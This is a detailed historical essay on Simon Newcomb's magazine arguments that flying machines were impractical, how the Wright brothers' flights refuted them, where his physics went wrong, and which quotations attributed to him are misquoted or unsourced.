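# Simon Newcomb's 1903 argument against the flying machine and its use as a lesson about expert doubt

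## Newcomb and his essays on flight, 1901 to 1908

Simon Newcomb (1835–1909) was an American astronomer who, late in life, wrote several magazine essays arguing that machines would not give people useful flight. The best known, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", appeared in the weekly The Independent on 22 October 1903. It argued that a machine built from known materials and driven by known sources of power was unlikely to carry a man through the air. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew such a machine 56 days later. The episode has become a standard example of an eminent expert wrongly calling something impossible, and people now cite it in disputes about what artificial intelligence will be able to do.

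In 1903, "flying machine" meant a heavier-than-air craft that stayed up by moving through the air. "Airship", or "dirigible balloon", meant a powered, steerable craft that floated because it was lighter than air. Newcomb distinguished between the two in his arguments, though "airship" in his 1901 title covers any aircraft.

### Newcomb's standing

Newcomb grew up in Nova Scotia with little formal schooling. In 1857 he took a job as a computer, a person who did calculations, at the Nautical Almanac Office, the government bureau that prepared astronomical tables for navigators. Twenty years later he became its director. He and George William Hill recalculated the major astronomical constants there, and his values were still the international standard in 1950. The Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal in 1890. He also wrote a book on political economy that John Maynard Keynes admired, a science-fiction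 novel, and regular articles for general magazines, which brought his opinions to the public. He earned his reputation through work unrelated to flight. Two years after his death, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) described him as "an authority who was quoted the world over".

### Flight before the Wrights

By 1903 people had been going up in balloons for more than a century, and the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower. Heavier-than-air flight had advanced much further than the jokes about it suggested. *The Achievement of Flight*, the opening chapter of a NASA documentary history, describes this progress in detail. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, some of them longer than 1,000 feet, before he died in a crash. In 1896 Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer,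 tested a biplane glider on the shore of Lake Michigan that was more advanced than any before it. Powered machines carrying people had done badly. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent three years on a biplane weighing nearly four tons, and in 1894 it rose a few inches and hit its guide rail.

Samuel Langley had come closest to powered human flight. Like Newcomb, he had made his name in astronomy, and he now ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. On 6 May 1896 he launched an unmanned, thirty-pound steam-powered model from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it flew more than half a mile. Wilbur Wright later wrote that he and his brother were encouraged to know that the head of the country's most prominent scientific institution believed human flight was possible. Because Langley and Newcomb disagreed, people could not settle the question just by deferring to a famous American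 astronomer.

Langley then built a version large enough to carry a man. On 7 October 1903 it left its launching track and fell into the Potomac, and a front-page headline the next day read *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903). It fell in again on 8 December. Langley blamed the launching gear and maintained that the machine had never had a fair trial. Scientific American's *Accidents to the Lebaudy* (1903), which also covers an accident to a French airship, put more of the blame on the operator's inability to control the craft and concluded that heavier-than-air machines are exceedingly hard to control. The issue is dated 19 December, two days after the Wrights had controlled their machine well enough to fly.

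### The essays of 1901 and 1903

Newcomb first wrote about flight before Langley's failures, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. The essay names no inventor of flying machines and no recent trial, so it is not obvious what prompted it. He wrote mainly against the belief that because the nineteenth century had produced so many wonders, the twentieth must produce a flying machine. He expected that if he said no, people would remind him of the philosophers who had declared things impossible that others later achieved. He therefore declined to answer yes or no, though his conclusion a few pages later was more or less no. He wrote that a vehicle able to carry even one man from place to place at pleasure "requires the discovery of some new metal ...". He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing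 heavier than an insect. He thought inventors might be able to build a steerable balloon, but he did not expect it to carry ordinary passengers and freight.

Newcomb's claim was conditional. He argued that ingenuity alone could not achieve flight, but he did not rule out flight for all time. In the same essay, he speculated freely about ships that would travel above the air if anyone learned to control gravity.

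Langley's trial clearly prompted Newcomb's *Independent* essay of October 1903, which appeared fifteen days after Langley's machine first went into the river. Newcomb reprinted the essay three years later in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*. In that version, he begins with Langley's trial, which "seems to have come to an abortive issue for the time". His main argument was that a flying machine gets worse at supporting itself as it gets bigger. He asked whether a machine of any size could hold up a man, and was reluctant to say yes. He thought that if anyone was to navigate the air with existing knowledge, it would be in a very large airship. He viewed the airship more favorably than he had in 1901.

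At least two Utah newspapers printed *The Prospects for Flying*, a digest of the essay. It calls the outlook from Newcomb's standpoint "very gloomy" and then reproduces his argument about size at length.

Newcomb did not mention the Wrights, although people who followed the subject knew who they were. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2023) points out that Langley had been in touch with the brothers and that Scientific American had written about them favourably in 1902 and again in 1903. This weakens the usual excuse for Newcomb, that hardly anyone had heard of them. Perhaps he did not follow the subject closely, which would be unsurprising in an astronomer of sixty-eight but is awkward for someone making claims about what its inventors could do.

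### The Wrights fly, and Newcomb reprints

On 17 December 1903, at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four powered flights into a wind of more than twenty miles an hour. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, though Orville's telegram to his father, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces, gives 57. Specialists accepted the news fairly soon. Chanute, who knew the Wrights, wrote in the *Popular Science Monthly* for March 1904 that they seemed to have produced a successful machine after three unfortunate attempts by others. *Today in Science History* reprints his article.

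The public took more than four years to believe that the Wrights had flown. *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (1940), by the brothers' authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, is the fullest account of the delay. It follows their work after Kitty Hawk, in a cow pasture outside Dayton, Ohio. Wilbur flew a complete circle there in September 1904. On 5 October 1905 he flew 24 miles in 38 minutes and landed because he had run out of fuel.

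Eight months after that flight, Newcomb signed the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy*, a collection of his essays. He wrote there that it had been his duty to revise the material and bring it up to date. The last chapter is "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", taken mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. It still opens with Langley's trial as if that were recent news, and it does not mention the Wrights. Near the end, Newcomb states that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can make a practicable machine for flying men long distances, and that this has been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

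This seems harder to excuse than anything he published in 1903. The reports that had reached Washington by June 1906 were thin and contradictory, and a reader could reasonably have doubted the 24-mile flight. But Newcomb went further and claimed to have demonstrated that such a flight was impossible.

### What he conceded in 1908

In May 1908 newspaper correspondents hid in the woods near Kitty Hawk and watched the Wrights fly, and their reports made front pages. By September Orville was flying in front of the Army at Fort Myer in Virginia. *How It Flies*, an early handbook of aviation, describes 1908 as the year the world suddenly realized that people could fly.

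Newcomb returned to the subject in the September issue of the London monthly The Nineteenth Century. Two New Zealand periodicals summarised the essay with long quotations. According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), he accepted that experience had shown flight to be practicable, and now disputed "the widespread impression that aerial flight is soon to play an important part" in commerce. So the common statement that he was quick to accept the Wrights' success is true in the limited sense that he accepted flight was possible, at least once newspapers had widely reported the evidence. Neither summary reports him saying that he had ever argued otherwise.

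He still denied nearly everything else. He said the flying machine could not compete with the ship, the train or even the mail-coach, and that it could not stop in the air for repairs. He had made the repair objection in 1901, with the same comparison to a steamship that sinks whenever her engine fails. He also thought the machine could not be made much larger. *A Glimpse into the Future*, an article in the magazine Progress of 2 November 1908, quotes him on this at length. He argued that a heavier machine needs larger wings, which weaken the structure, and that strengthening it adds weight again, so the machine soon reaches a ceiling, "Whether the limit be one, two, or three men". He wrote of carrying two men "instead of one as at present".

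That was out of date when it appeared. According to Kelly, each of the Wright brothers had taken up their mechanic, Charles Furnas, on 14 May, and one of those flights covered nearly three miles. The writer in Progress noticed the error at once and replied that the Wrights had carried a second man without enlarging the machine. He still agreed with Newcomb that the aeroplane was unlikely to become an important carrier if inventors kept to their present approach.

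Newcomb was almost as doubtful about the airship, which he had recommended in 1903. He calculated that it would have to be at least half a mile long and 600 feet across to compete with ocean steamers. In war, he argued, one man with a repeating rifle could disable a fleet of airships, so they would have to fly two miles up. A bomb dropped from that height would take almost half a minute to fall, and a moving warship would no longer be underneath it. He thought airships could be of some use in reconnaissance, but that the other cases in which they would serve a purpose were "few and unimportant".

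Newcomb also changed the purpose of his list of hypothetical discoveries. In the 1906 book, he used it to show what any flying machine would require: either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel together with some unsuspected force, or a way to reverse gravity. In 1908, he included an alloy ten times as strong as steel among the discoveries that would force everyone to revise their forecasts of what flight might be good for. He was now arguing against useful flight rather than flight itself, but he kept most of his earlier argument. He died in July 1909.

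### Did Newcomb make editors disbelieve the Wrights?

Kelly thought Newcomb had done real damage. He conceded that relatively few people read articles like the one in The Independent, but they were "seen by editors, editorial writers, and others", and an editor who is sure that something is impossible will not print a report that somebody has done it. A bibliography of the Wrights places Kelly's article in Harper's Magazine for August 1940. One web copy dates it to August 1955, but that must be a mistake, because the article quotes a recent conversation with Orville Wright, who died in 1948. Kelly was therefore collecting memories about thirty-five years old. He was also close to one side of the story, as Orville later read and corrected the manuscript of Kelly's biography of the brothers.

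Kelly's interviews with Dayton newspapermen do not support the claim about Newcomb, since neither they nor Kelly mention him or any other scientist. Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of the Dayton Daily News, remembered trolley passengers coming in to ask why the paper had nothing about the flights they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," he told Kelly. Luther Beard of the Dayton Journal often rode home on the same trolley as the brothers and felt sorry for them. When Orville confirmed to him that they sometimes stayed up for five minutes, Beard took his casual tone as a sign that there was no story. Kelly, then a young reporter in a nearby town, read an item about the flights and dismissed it without going to look.

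They mention instead that newspapermen confused the Wrights' machine with Santos-Dumont's balloon, which had already flown round the Eiffel Tower, so circling a pasture seemed unimpressive. When the brothers invited the press to a trial in the spring of 1904, a dozen or more reporters came, but the engine ran badly and the machine went about sixty feet. People also remembered Langley's two recent public failures, and *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a Scientific American article, expressed regret over the hostile newspaper comment they had provoked.

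Scientific American's disbelief is the most telling case, because its editors could follow a technical argument and would have known of Newcomb's. They had praised the Wrights before Kitty Hawk, and in December 1905 they still called a half-mile flight by the brothers one of the most promising results to date. But in 1906 they refused to believe reports of much longer flights. Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) quotes their argument, which was that American reporters would have found out about such flights long ago and published the news everywhere, and which did not involve physics. Meanwhile, the Dayton papers were printing almost nothing about the flights because they did not believe the reports.

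The public was also less sure that flight was impossible than Kelly made out. University of Houston's *The Hidden Wright Brothers* cites the historian Roger Bilstein, who found widespread confidence around 1900 that aeroplanes were bound to come. Still, Wilbur Wright complained in 1906 that scientists in general had thought it discreditable to work on flight, and the Utah digest shows that Newcomb's reasoning reached ordinary newspaper offices. Newcomb may well have added something to the general scorn. But when Kelly pressed Kumler for an explanation, Kumler said "we were just plain dumb", and Kelly cites no editor who turned down a story because of Newcomb.

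## Newcomb's argument, premise by premise

Newcomb gave four main reasons for thinking that nobody could build a man-carrying flying machine with the materials and engines of his day. All four are in the 1906 book. He regarded most of them as preliminary difficulties and thought only the one about size might be insurmountable.

### Premise 1: the larger the machine, the worse it supports itself

If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Engineers call this the square-cube law, and it holds for any shape. Newcomb imagined an inventor building a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button round the room, then a second one with every dimension doubled. He reckoned that the larger machine might carry two or three buttons but never more than four, since four times the wing area supports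 only four times the total weight, and the machine now weighs eight times as much. He asked how many such enlargements it would take before the machine could not hold itself up.

Newcomb left the question open, but his figures are enough to answer it. If the doubled machine carries exactly three buttons, the original must weigh a quarter as much as the one button it carries. Doubling the size again raises the load to four buttons, and a third doubling makes the machine too heavy to leave the ground. By this reasoning, nothing much more than a foot long should fly.

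The mistake is to keep the speed fixed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρV²SC

where L is the lift, which equals the weight in steady level flight, ρ is the density of the air, V is the wing's speed through the air and S is its area. C, the lift coefficient, is a number that depends on the wing's shape and on the angle at which it meets the air. The squared speed was old knowledge: *The Achievement of Flight* credits it to seventeenth-century experiments by Edme Mariotte and Christiaan Huygens. When the inventor doubles every length, L must rise eight times and S rises four times, so V² must double. The machine has to fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster, and it can then carry eight buttons.

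The extra speed requires more power, because power is drag multiplied by speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag rises eight times along with the weight, so the power needed rises by a factor of 8 × √2, which is 2^3.5 or about 11.3. Newcomb thought the doubled engine would give more than four times the original power but less than eight times. The engine's power therefore grows more slowly than the power needed, which is the best version of his argument. Each enlargement uses up some of the engine's margin until none is left.

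The size at which a flying machine becomes too heavy to fly depends on its engine's power-to-weight ratio (power per unit of weight), which the square-cube law does not provide. The power shortfall also grows slowly with size. If engine power increases in proportion to the machine's weight, doubling the power-to-weight ratio allows a machine four times as long and 64 times as heavy. To show that a man was too heavy to carry, Newcomb would have had to look up figures for some engines and do the calculation, which he never did.

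Newcomb had already granted that speed could make up for small wings. He wrote that an aeroplane, by which he meant the flat, slightly tilted surface that holds the machine up, will bear any required weight at the right speed. He added that, friction aside, going faster takes less power. If that held at useful speeds, it would have removed his objection.

He also accepted a reply from Alexander Graham Bell, who was trying to build kites large enough to carry a man and an engine. Bell set out his method in "Tetrahedral Principle in Kite Structure", which Wolfram lists in the National Geographic Magazine for June 1903. Instead of enlarging one kite, Bell proposed joining many small ones. *How to Make Alexander Graham Bell's Winged-Cell Tetrahedron Kite*, in Cape Breton's Magazine, quotes his observation that the joined kite weighs less than its separate parts but has the same surface. He settled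 on a cell shaped like a pyramid with four triangular faces. Four cells joined at the corners have four times the weight and wing area of one.

Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines of different sizes built on the same model throughout. He joked that enough humming-birds could carry an excursion party, but asked how anyone would apply the combined force of ten thousand watch-case machines. That was a fair question about Bell's kites. According to Kaya, in *Alexander Graham Bell's Tetrahedral Kites*, one with 3,393 cells held an army lieutenant 168 feet above a lake for seven minutes in December 1907 while a boat towed it, but the kites never became an aircraft. Still, Newcomb had conceded more than he seemed to notice, since his law now limited only inventors who chose to copy a single design at larger and larger sizes.

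Newcomb's law was a sound warning to Langley, who came close to simply enlarging a small model. Chanute (1904), in a paper he read thirteen days after the Wrights flew, judged from newspaper photographs that Langley's full-sized machine was an enlargement of his successful models, and that this would make it very frail. The reason is the one Newcomb gave: if a wing's dimensions double and its load grows in proportion to its volume, the bending stress in it doubles too.

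If the argument is that a man was too heavy to fly, a test that Newcomb knew about had already refuted it. He cites Maxim's trial of 1894 to show that an aeroplane will rise if it goes fast enough. Maxim had built the machine for three men, and Chanute reports that at 36 miles an hour the air held up all 8,000 pounds of it. It was unstable and soon broke, but it was not too heavy. The table compares it with a steam machine that the French inventor Clément Ader tested in 1897 and with the Wright Flyer of 1903. The figures for the first two come from Chanute, and those for the Flyer come from The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica*.

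| Machine | Loaded weight (lb) | Wing area (sq ft) | Horsepower | Lb per sq ft | Lb per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 363 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 270 | 40 | 4.1 | 27.5 |
| Wright, 1903 | 750 | 510 | 12 | 1.5 | 62.5 |

Chanute found that small powered models had sustained 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer sustained more, even though the square-cube law gives small models an advantage, by using large wings and flying slowly. The National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer* says that the brothers enlarged the wings to more than 500 square feet to carry the engine and propellers, and that the larger wings added weight in turn. Newcomb had in mind this cycle of added weight requiring still more weight, and for the Wrights it ended at 605 pounds without the pilot.

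In 1901 Newcomb inferred from this law that the smallest possible machine would succeed first, and he forecast a watchmaker's flyer carrying an insect. Langley's thirty-pound model had flown five years earlier. Chanute counts three flights of about three-quarters of a mile each in 1896, and Library of America quotes Langley telling magazine readers afterwards that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight". Newcomb may have been talking about payload, in which case Langley's models do not strictly contradict his forecast, since they had no cargo and a machine that carries only an insect could itself weigh thirty pounds. They still contradict his reasoning, because he went on to say that once the watchmaker's flyer existed, people could see whether a slightly larger one was possible, and Langley had by then flown a much larger one.

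### Premise 2: a man is dead weight, and no engine matches muscle

A bird has its wings, power and brain in one body, but a flying machine needs a man to guide it. Newcomb counted the man as 150 pounds of dead weight, which he believed was more than any flying bird weighs. The condor, one of the heaviest flying birds, was said to have difficulty flying after a large meal. The builder also had to do without muscle, which responds instantly to a brain and pushes and pulls in ways no motor can. Newcomb thought the only substitutes available were "crude and clumsy" steam engines and electric batteries.

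He was about right on the man's weight. *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications* allows 145 pounds for the pilot, nearly a fifth of the loaded machine. But his comparison of engines with muscle matters mainly if the machine flaps its wings. According to *The Achievement of Flight*, the English squire George Cayley had abandoned flapping wings by 1804, when he launched a small glider with a fixed wing for lift and a tail for control, and treated propulsion as a separate problem. An engine in such a machine only has to turn a propeller. Newcomb accepted the fixed wing when he explained the aeroplane, but still judged engines as if they had to do the work of a bird's breast muscles.

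The remaining issue is power for weight. Newcomb names steam and electricity and never mentions petrol, but the engine figures give little support to the idea that petrol was the one thing he missed. The Wrights' petrol engine weighed 152 pounds and gave 12 horsepower, or nearly 13 pounds per horsepower, while Chanute gives about 7 pounds per horsepower for Ader's steam engine. This comparison may overstate steam's advantage, since Chanute does not say whether he included the boiler and water. Ader's trouble, however, was balance. The French army officers who supervised his test found the machine's equilibrium so poor that the government refused him more money.

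The Wrights also did the calculation that Newcomb had not. *Wright Flyer* quotes Orville as recalling that they had worked out in advance that a 630-pound machine would need 90 pounds of thrust. When they tested the propellers, they got 132 pounds. At the same ratio of weight to thrust, a 750-pound machine needs about 107 pounds, which takes roughly 9 horsepower of useful power at the Flyer's speed of 31 miles an hour. The engine's 12 horsepower was enough to supply this, allowing for the power lost in the propellers.

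Newcomb overlooked control. He says that no machine can navigate the air unless something living guides it, but then considers the man only as a load and never asks how he would guide it. Chanute thought that Maxim, Ader and Langley had failed simply because their machines lacked stability, and that they might have flown if they had provided balance and strength. The Wrights made thousands of glides between 1900 and 1903 before they relied on a motor. The National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* explains that the pilot of their machine lay in a cradle and shifted his hips, which pulled wires that twisted the wing tips in opposite directions and moved the rudder. These controls took little weight or power, and comparing lift with weight would not have shown the need for them. A sceptic who knew the field could have made a better case about control than Newcomb made about size,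 by pointing out that a gust of wind had killed Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of his day.

### Premise 3: a machine that stays up by speed cannot land safely

Newcomb pictured an aeroplane ten feet square, which he thought would carry a man at no more than "a few hundred feet a second". He doubted that the man could stop safely, because he would begin to fall if he slowed down, and tilting the plane more steeply would only increase the resistance. Newcomb also argued that an engine failure would kill him, a point he had made in 1901 with the example of a sinking steamship.

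Landing at 200 feet a second would indeed have been a terrible problem. The Flyer's 31 miles an hour is about 45 feet a second, so Newcomb's machine would have touched down more than four times as fast, with about nineteen times the energy per pound. But the speed came from the wing he had chosen. A 150-pound man on 100 square feet of wing is a load of 1.5 pounds per square foot, almost exactly the Flyer's. With an equally good wing, the man could have stayed up at the Flyer's speed. Even to carry the Flyer's full 750 pounds, a wing that good and still only 100 square feet would have needed about 70 miles an hour, or roughly 100 feet a second.

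The difference lies in the lift coefficient. The Flyer's figures give a C of about 0.6, while Newcomb's plane, carrying only the man at 200 feet a second, needs 0.03. He was thinking of a thin flat surface, barely tilted. Lilienthal had shown that at small angles a curved wing gives three to seven times the support of a flat one. Chanute's *Experiments in Flying* had reported this in McClure's in June 1900, fifteen months before the magazine published Newcomb's first essay.

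Chanute's article also explains how to land. A landing sparrow throws its body back and tilts its wings until they are nearly square to its path, so that the air stops it and it drops lightly to the ground. Chanute's assistants tried this "with misgivings" and found that it worked. They made about 1,000 glides on to soft sand without a sprained ankle. In terms of the formula, the pilot raises C as V falls, and so keeps most of his lift until he is almost down. Newcomb had considered tilting the plane and rejected it because it added resistance, but a pilot needs that resistance to stop. In 1906 Newcomb still doubted that any inventor had put a demonstrably successful answer on paper.

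Landing into the wind, as gliders did, also helps. On its longest flight of 17 December 1903, the Flyer moved over the ground at only about 10 miles an hour.

Newcomb's claim that any derangement of the machinery would "necessarily" be fatal was much too strong. A flying machine whose engine stops can still glide. Chanute's two-winged glider came down about one foot for every six it went forward. If a machine glided as well and its engine stopped at 500 feet, the pilot would have about 3,000 feet in which to find a field. Langley's models came down safely each time in 1896, fit to fly again. Wilbur Wright's 24-mile flight in 1905 ended when he ran out of fuel and landed normally. Other failures could certainly kill. The English engineer Percy Pilcher died in 1899, two days after the tail of a glider he was flying collapsed.

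Newcomb saw one way around the landing problem. A surface that whirls in a circle, like the toy that rises when a child spins it, gets its lift without moving forward. He wondered why more people had not tried two sets of sails turning in opposite directions, and thought this was the approach to pursue if a flying machine were possible. Helicopters came decades later, and some of them used this arrangement.

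### Premise 4: old problems yield to discovery, not to ingenuity

Newcomb based his last argument not on aerodynamics but on the difference between discovery, which finds new laws or possibilities in nature, and invention, which puts them to use. Everyone knew Guglielmo Marconi's name, he wrote, but Marconi's wireless telegraph depended on discoveries by James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz. From such cases he inferred that when generations have worked on a problem in vain, someone solves it only after discovering "some agency of which they have had no conception". He thought a clever man in 1800, asked to imagine the wonders of the coming century, would have named the flying machine but missed the railway and the telegraph. He concluded that flight needed a great discovery and that inventors were wasting their time. He suggested that flight might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians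 had eventually shown to be impossible.

The rule fits wireless well. The geometrical comparison is much weaker, because mathematicians had a proof, while Newcomb had only a list of failures. He could fairly say that birds do not prove that men can fly, but by 1903 men had made thousands of glides, which were better evidence.

Newcomb also treated all the failures alike. Chanute had spent years working out why each earlier attempt had failed, and expected success to come by "a process of evolution", with each experimenter getting a little further than the last, as had happened with the bicycle over some eighty years. In 1900 he thought it not at all improbable that someone would fly about a mile with a motor within a year or so. He was too hopeful about the date but right about how it would happen. Anyone applying Newcomb's rule would have counted this work as further failure, since nobody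 had yet flown.

There is some case for counting the petrol engine as the new agency. Cayley understood what an aeroplane needed but had no light engine, and *The Achievement of Flight* suggests that this is probably why he turned to balloons for four decades. The Wrights had one. But this doesn't help Newcomb's argument much, because Santos-Dumont had flown his airship round the Eiffel Tower with a petrol motor in 1901. If the engine was the discovery that flight required, it already existed when Newcomb wrote, so his forecast was wrong even though his rule survived. If it was not, the Wrights flew without such a discovery, which contradicts his rule.

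Newcomb had asked for the discovery of a new metal or a new force. Someone could still save his rule by also counting the Wrights' wind-tunnel work and system of control, which were discoveries in an ordinary sense. But the Wrights learned these things through patient trials with wings and gliders, the sort of work he expected to fail.

### Large airships and large aeroplanes

Newcomb had the physics of airships right. An airship floats, so its lifting power grows with its volume. An airship with every dimension doubled lifts eight times as much but meets only four times the resistance at the same speed, so it needs half as much power per ton of lift. Newcomb pointed out that steamships had grown so large for the same reason. He suggested an airship at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long, perhaps with a skin of very thin steel, and thought it might go much faster than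 the fastest Atlantic liner. Chanute made the same point about Count Zeppelin's 420-foot airship of 1900, whose size he called "a great element of success". In the 1930s, German airships about 800 feet long carried paying passengers across the Atlantic at roughly twice the speed of the liners.

Chanute, who had believed in flight for decades, took the square-cube law as seriously as Newcomb did and also agreed with him about large aeroplanes. In his paper praising the Wrights' success, he said that flying machines would have to stay small and carry few passengers, because enlarging a design increases its weight as the cube of its length but its wing area only as the square. He expected higher speeds to allow smaller wings, but not much cargo. He used the law to predict how much a flying machine would carry, and even that prediction was far too cautious, because later designers found much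 more power and speed than he had allowed for.

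## What Newcomb and the New York Times wrote, and what is quoted

Most people who cite Newcomb on flight know him from one or two sentences. Some of the sentences people quote appear in several wordings, and one of the most popular may not be his. Writers also quote them alongside New York Times editorials from the same autumn, which made different arguments.

### "Unpractical and insignificant"

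Collections of bad predictions often quote Newcomb as saying, in 1902, "Flight by machines heavier than air is unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible." Nobody seems to know where he said it. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people often repeat the line but never give a source, and cites Laura Ward and Robert Allen's 2003 book *Foolish Words* as an example. The site's editor asks readers to write in if they know of a primary source. MacTutor's *Simon Newcomb*, a page on the University of St Andrews's history of mathematics site, gives the line without a source or date.

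The year is suspicious, because Newcomb's known essays on flight appeared in 1901, 1903 and 1908. The line is not in the 1901 essay or the 1906 book. His closest known statement is from 1908, when, The Dominion reported, he called the cases in which an airship would be useful "few and unimportant". The line may be someone's summary of his opinions, and it doesn't distort them badly. In 1901 Newcomb doubted that anyone could build a flying machine without a new discovery, and added that even a working one would hardly get a Bostonian to New York faster or more cheaply than the train.

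A quotation with no known source may still be genuine. Another unsourced line has Newcomb saying in 1888 that we are probably nearing the limit of all we can know about astronomy. His biographers, writing in Physics Today, connect the remark with a real talk. In it he was discussing the older astronomy, which catalogued bodies and computed their motions, and he also said there was still a great deal to learn. A similar origin could be found for "unpractical and insignificant", but until then the line is not evidence of what Newcomb thought. The same goes for a sentence on QuotesLyfe's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* that calls all attempts at aviation "foredoomed to failure from the engineering standpoint", which is also missing from the 1901 essay and the 1906 book.

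### The "demonstration" sentence

The most damaging sentence that people quote from Newcomb is genuine. In the last paragraph of his 1906 chapter, he wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could give "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances through the air". He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

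The date of the sentence is less clear. It is not in the 1901 essay, so it came either from the chapter's other source, The Independent of 22 October 1903, or from Newcomb's revisions for the book in 1906.

The way people have quoted the 1903 essay suggests that the demonstration sentence dates from 1906. Kelly, who wanted to show that Newcomb had taught the public to think flight was nonsense, quoted the landing passage from The Independent. Beaty (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: Newcomb's paper*, gives page numbers in The Independent for that passage and the one about a man's dead weight, but takes the demonstration sentence from science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* and dates it to 1906. Today in Science History also cites The Independent by page for two other passages, but cites only Clarke's book for this one. Anyone looking through the essay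 for an embarrassing quotation would surely have picked this sentence if it had been there. This is only an argument from silence, and checking the printed issue could overturn it, but 1906 is the safe date for now.

In the usual version, Newcomb announces that he has demonstrated the impossibility of flight, and the Wrights prove him wrong eight weeks later. If he wrote the sentence for the book, he wrote it about two and a half years after they had flown. He would then have been less dogmatic in 1903, and more stubborn in 1906, than his reputation suggests.

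Writers began to change Newcomb's wording soon after his death. In September 1911 Scientific American used the sentence to celebrate a flight from St Louis to New York by an aviator named Atwood. The writer changed "seems to the writer" to "I consider", and changed "then we may have a flying-machine", which Newcomb had said would follow certain discoveries, to "then, and not till then". The article also said that Newcomb had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", a phrase he did not use in the 1901 essay or the 1906 chapter. Still, the writer was fairer than many later ones, because he included the discoveries that Newcomb thought could change the position. The occasion was also suitable, because Newcomb had written about long distances. Atwood's flight plainly contradicted the sentence as it stands, which the 852 feet at Kitty Hawk had not done.

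Clarke's version, as Beaty copied it, has "practical machine" instead of "practicable machine" and "man shall fly" instead of "men shall fly". The first change slightly alters the meaning, because "practicable" means able to be made to work, while "practical" means useful. *Historical Perspective*, an undated web page about the impossibility of flight, contains both changes, so its author probably copied Clarke or someone who had. The page also credits Newcomb with examples about spiders, eagles and ostriches. None of these animals appears in his chapter, which mentions a flea, an ant, a greyhound, an elephant and a condor.

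### What changed between 1903 and 1906

Newcomb's comparison of flight with squaring the circle is also genuine. He asked whether inventors might eventually have to admit that flight was "one of that great class of problems" with which man can never cope. In 1903 he immediately qualified the question, but the qualification is not in the book. The table compares this and some other passages in the two versions. The 1903 wording in the first three rows comes from Today in Science History, and in the last row from Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024).

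| Subject | The Independent, 1903 | *Side-lights on Astronomy*, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether flight is like squaring the circle | "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion from any past experience" | No equivalent |
| What success requires | "I do think that success must await progress of a different kind" | "It is quite clear to me" that success depends on another sort of progress |
| Flight between continents by new natural forces | "Quite likely the twentieth century is destined to see" them | "it is not impossible that the twentieth century may be destined" to reveal them |
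| Tilting the wing to slow down | "increases the resistance necessary to move it" | "increases the resistance to the sustaining force" |

The last change is a small technical correction, which shows that Newcomb went over the text phrase by phrase. The other changes make the text more pessimistic. He removed a disclaimer, replaced "I do think" with "quite clear", and went from expecting the new forces to only not ruling them out. He did this while reports of the Wrights' flights were accumulating, which should have made him less pessimistic.

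Part of this has a more innocent explanation. The first three changes are all close to places where Newcomb inserted material from his 1901 McClure's essay. In the book, a passage from that essay about what a wise man in 1800 would have predicted follows the question about the circle, where the disclaimer would have been. Before the sentence about new forces, he inserted another passage, which says that even the profoundest philosopher can only answer "I do not know" when asked whether people will ever discover the cause of gravity. "Quite likely" would have read oddly after that. So he may have made these changes partly to fit the inserted passages, although this does not explain why he was now "quite clear" about what success required.

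The 1903 wording also calls for some caution, since Today in Science History contains copying errors. Its version of the demonstration sentence has men flying "along distances" and omits the words "of any physical fact". The landing passage is more reliable, because Beaty and Futility Closet give the same phrase about resistance.

Because the chapter combines two essays, a quotation from it may date from 1901, 1903 or 1906. In 1901, for example, McClure's published Newcomb's statement that the smallest possible flying machine will be the first to succeed, his comparison of two machines built to different scales, and his series of animals from the flea to the elephant. *The Prospects for Flying*, the newspaper digest of the 1903 essay, has none of these passages and goes straight from the law about size to the inventor with his tiny machine. Newcomb probably added them for the book, though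 whoever made the digest could have cut them. The digest shows that the 1903 essay included the button-carrying machine and the recommendation of airships in nearly the same words, although it puts the machine in a match-case and the book puts it in a watch-case.

Newcomb himself dropped the disclaimer from the book, so anyone who quotes the circle passage from there can't be blamed for leaving it out. OpenQuotes' *Simon Newcomb quotes* has a much worse version, which calls flight a problem "with which men will never have to cope". This wording turns Newcomb's question into a statement and suggests that flight will not be difficult for anyone.

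### Clarke's story about Newcomb and the Wrights

Clarke also told a story in *Profiles of the Future* about Newcomb's reaction to the news that the Wrights had flown. In the story, Newcomb is only briefly taken aback. He grants that a flying machine may be marginally possible but says it will have no practical importance, because it could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

The part about practical importance fits Newcomb's 1908 essay. But by then he regarded the possibility of flight as settled, which concedes more than Clarke says he did. He also did not rule out a passenger, since he expected a limit of "one, two, or three men".

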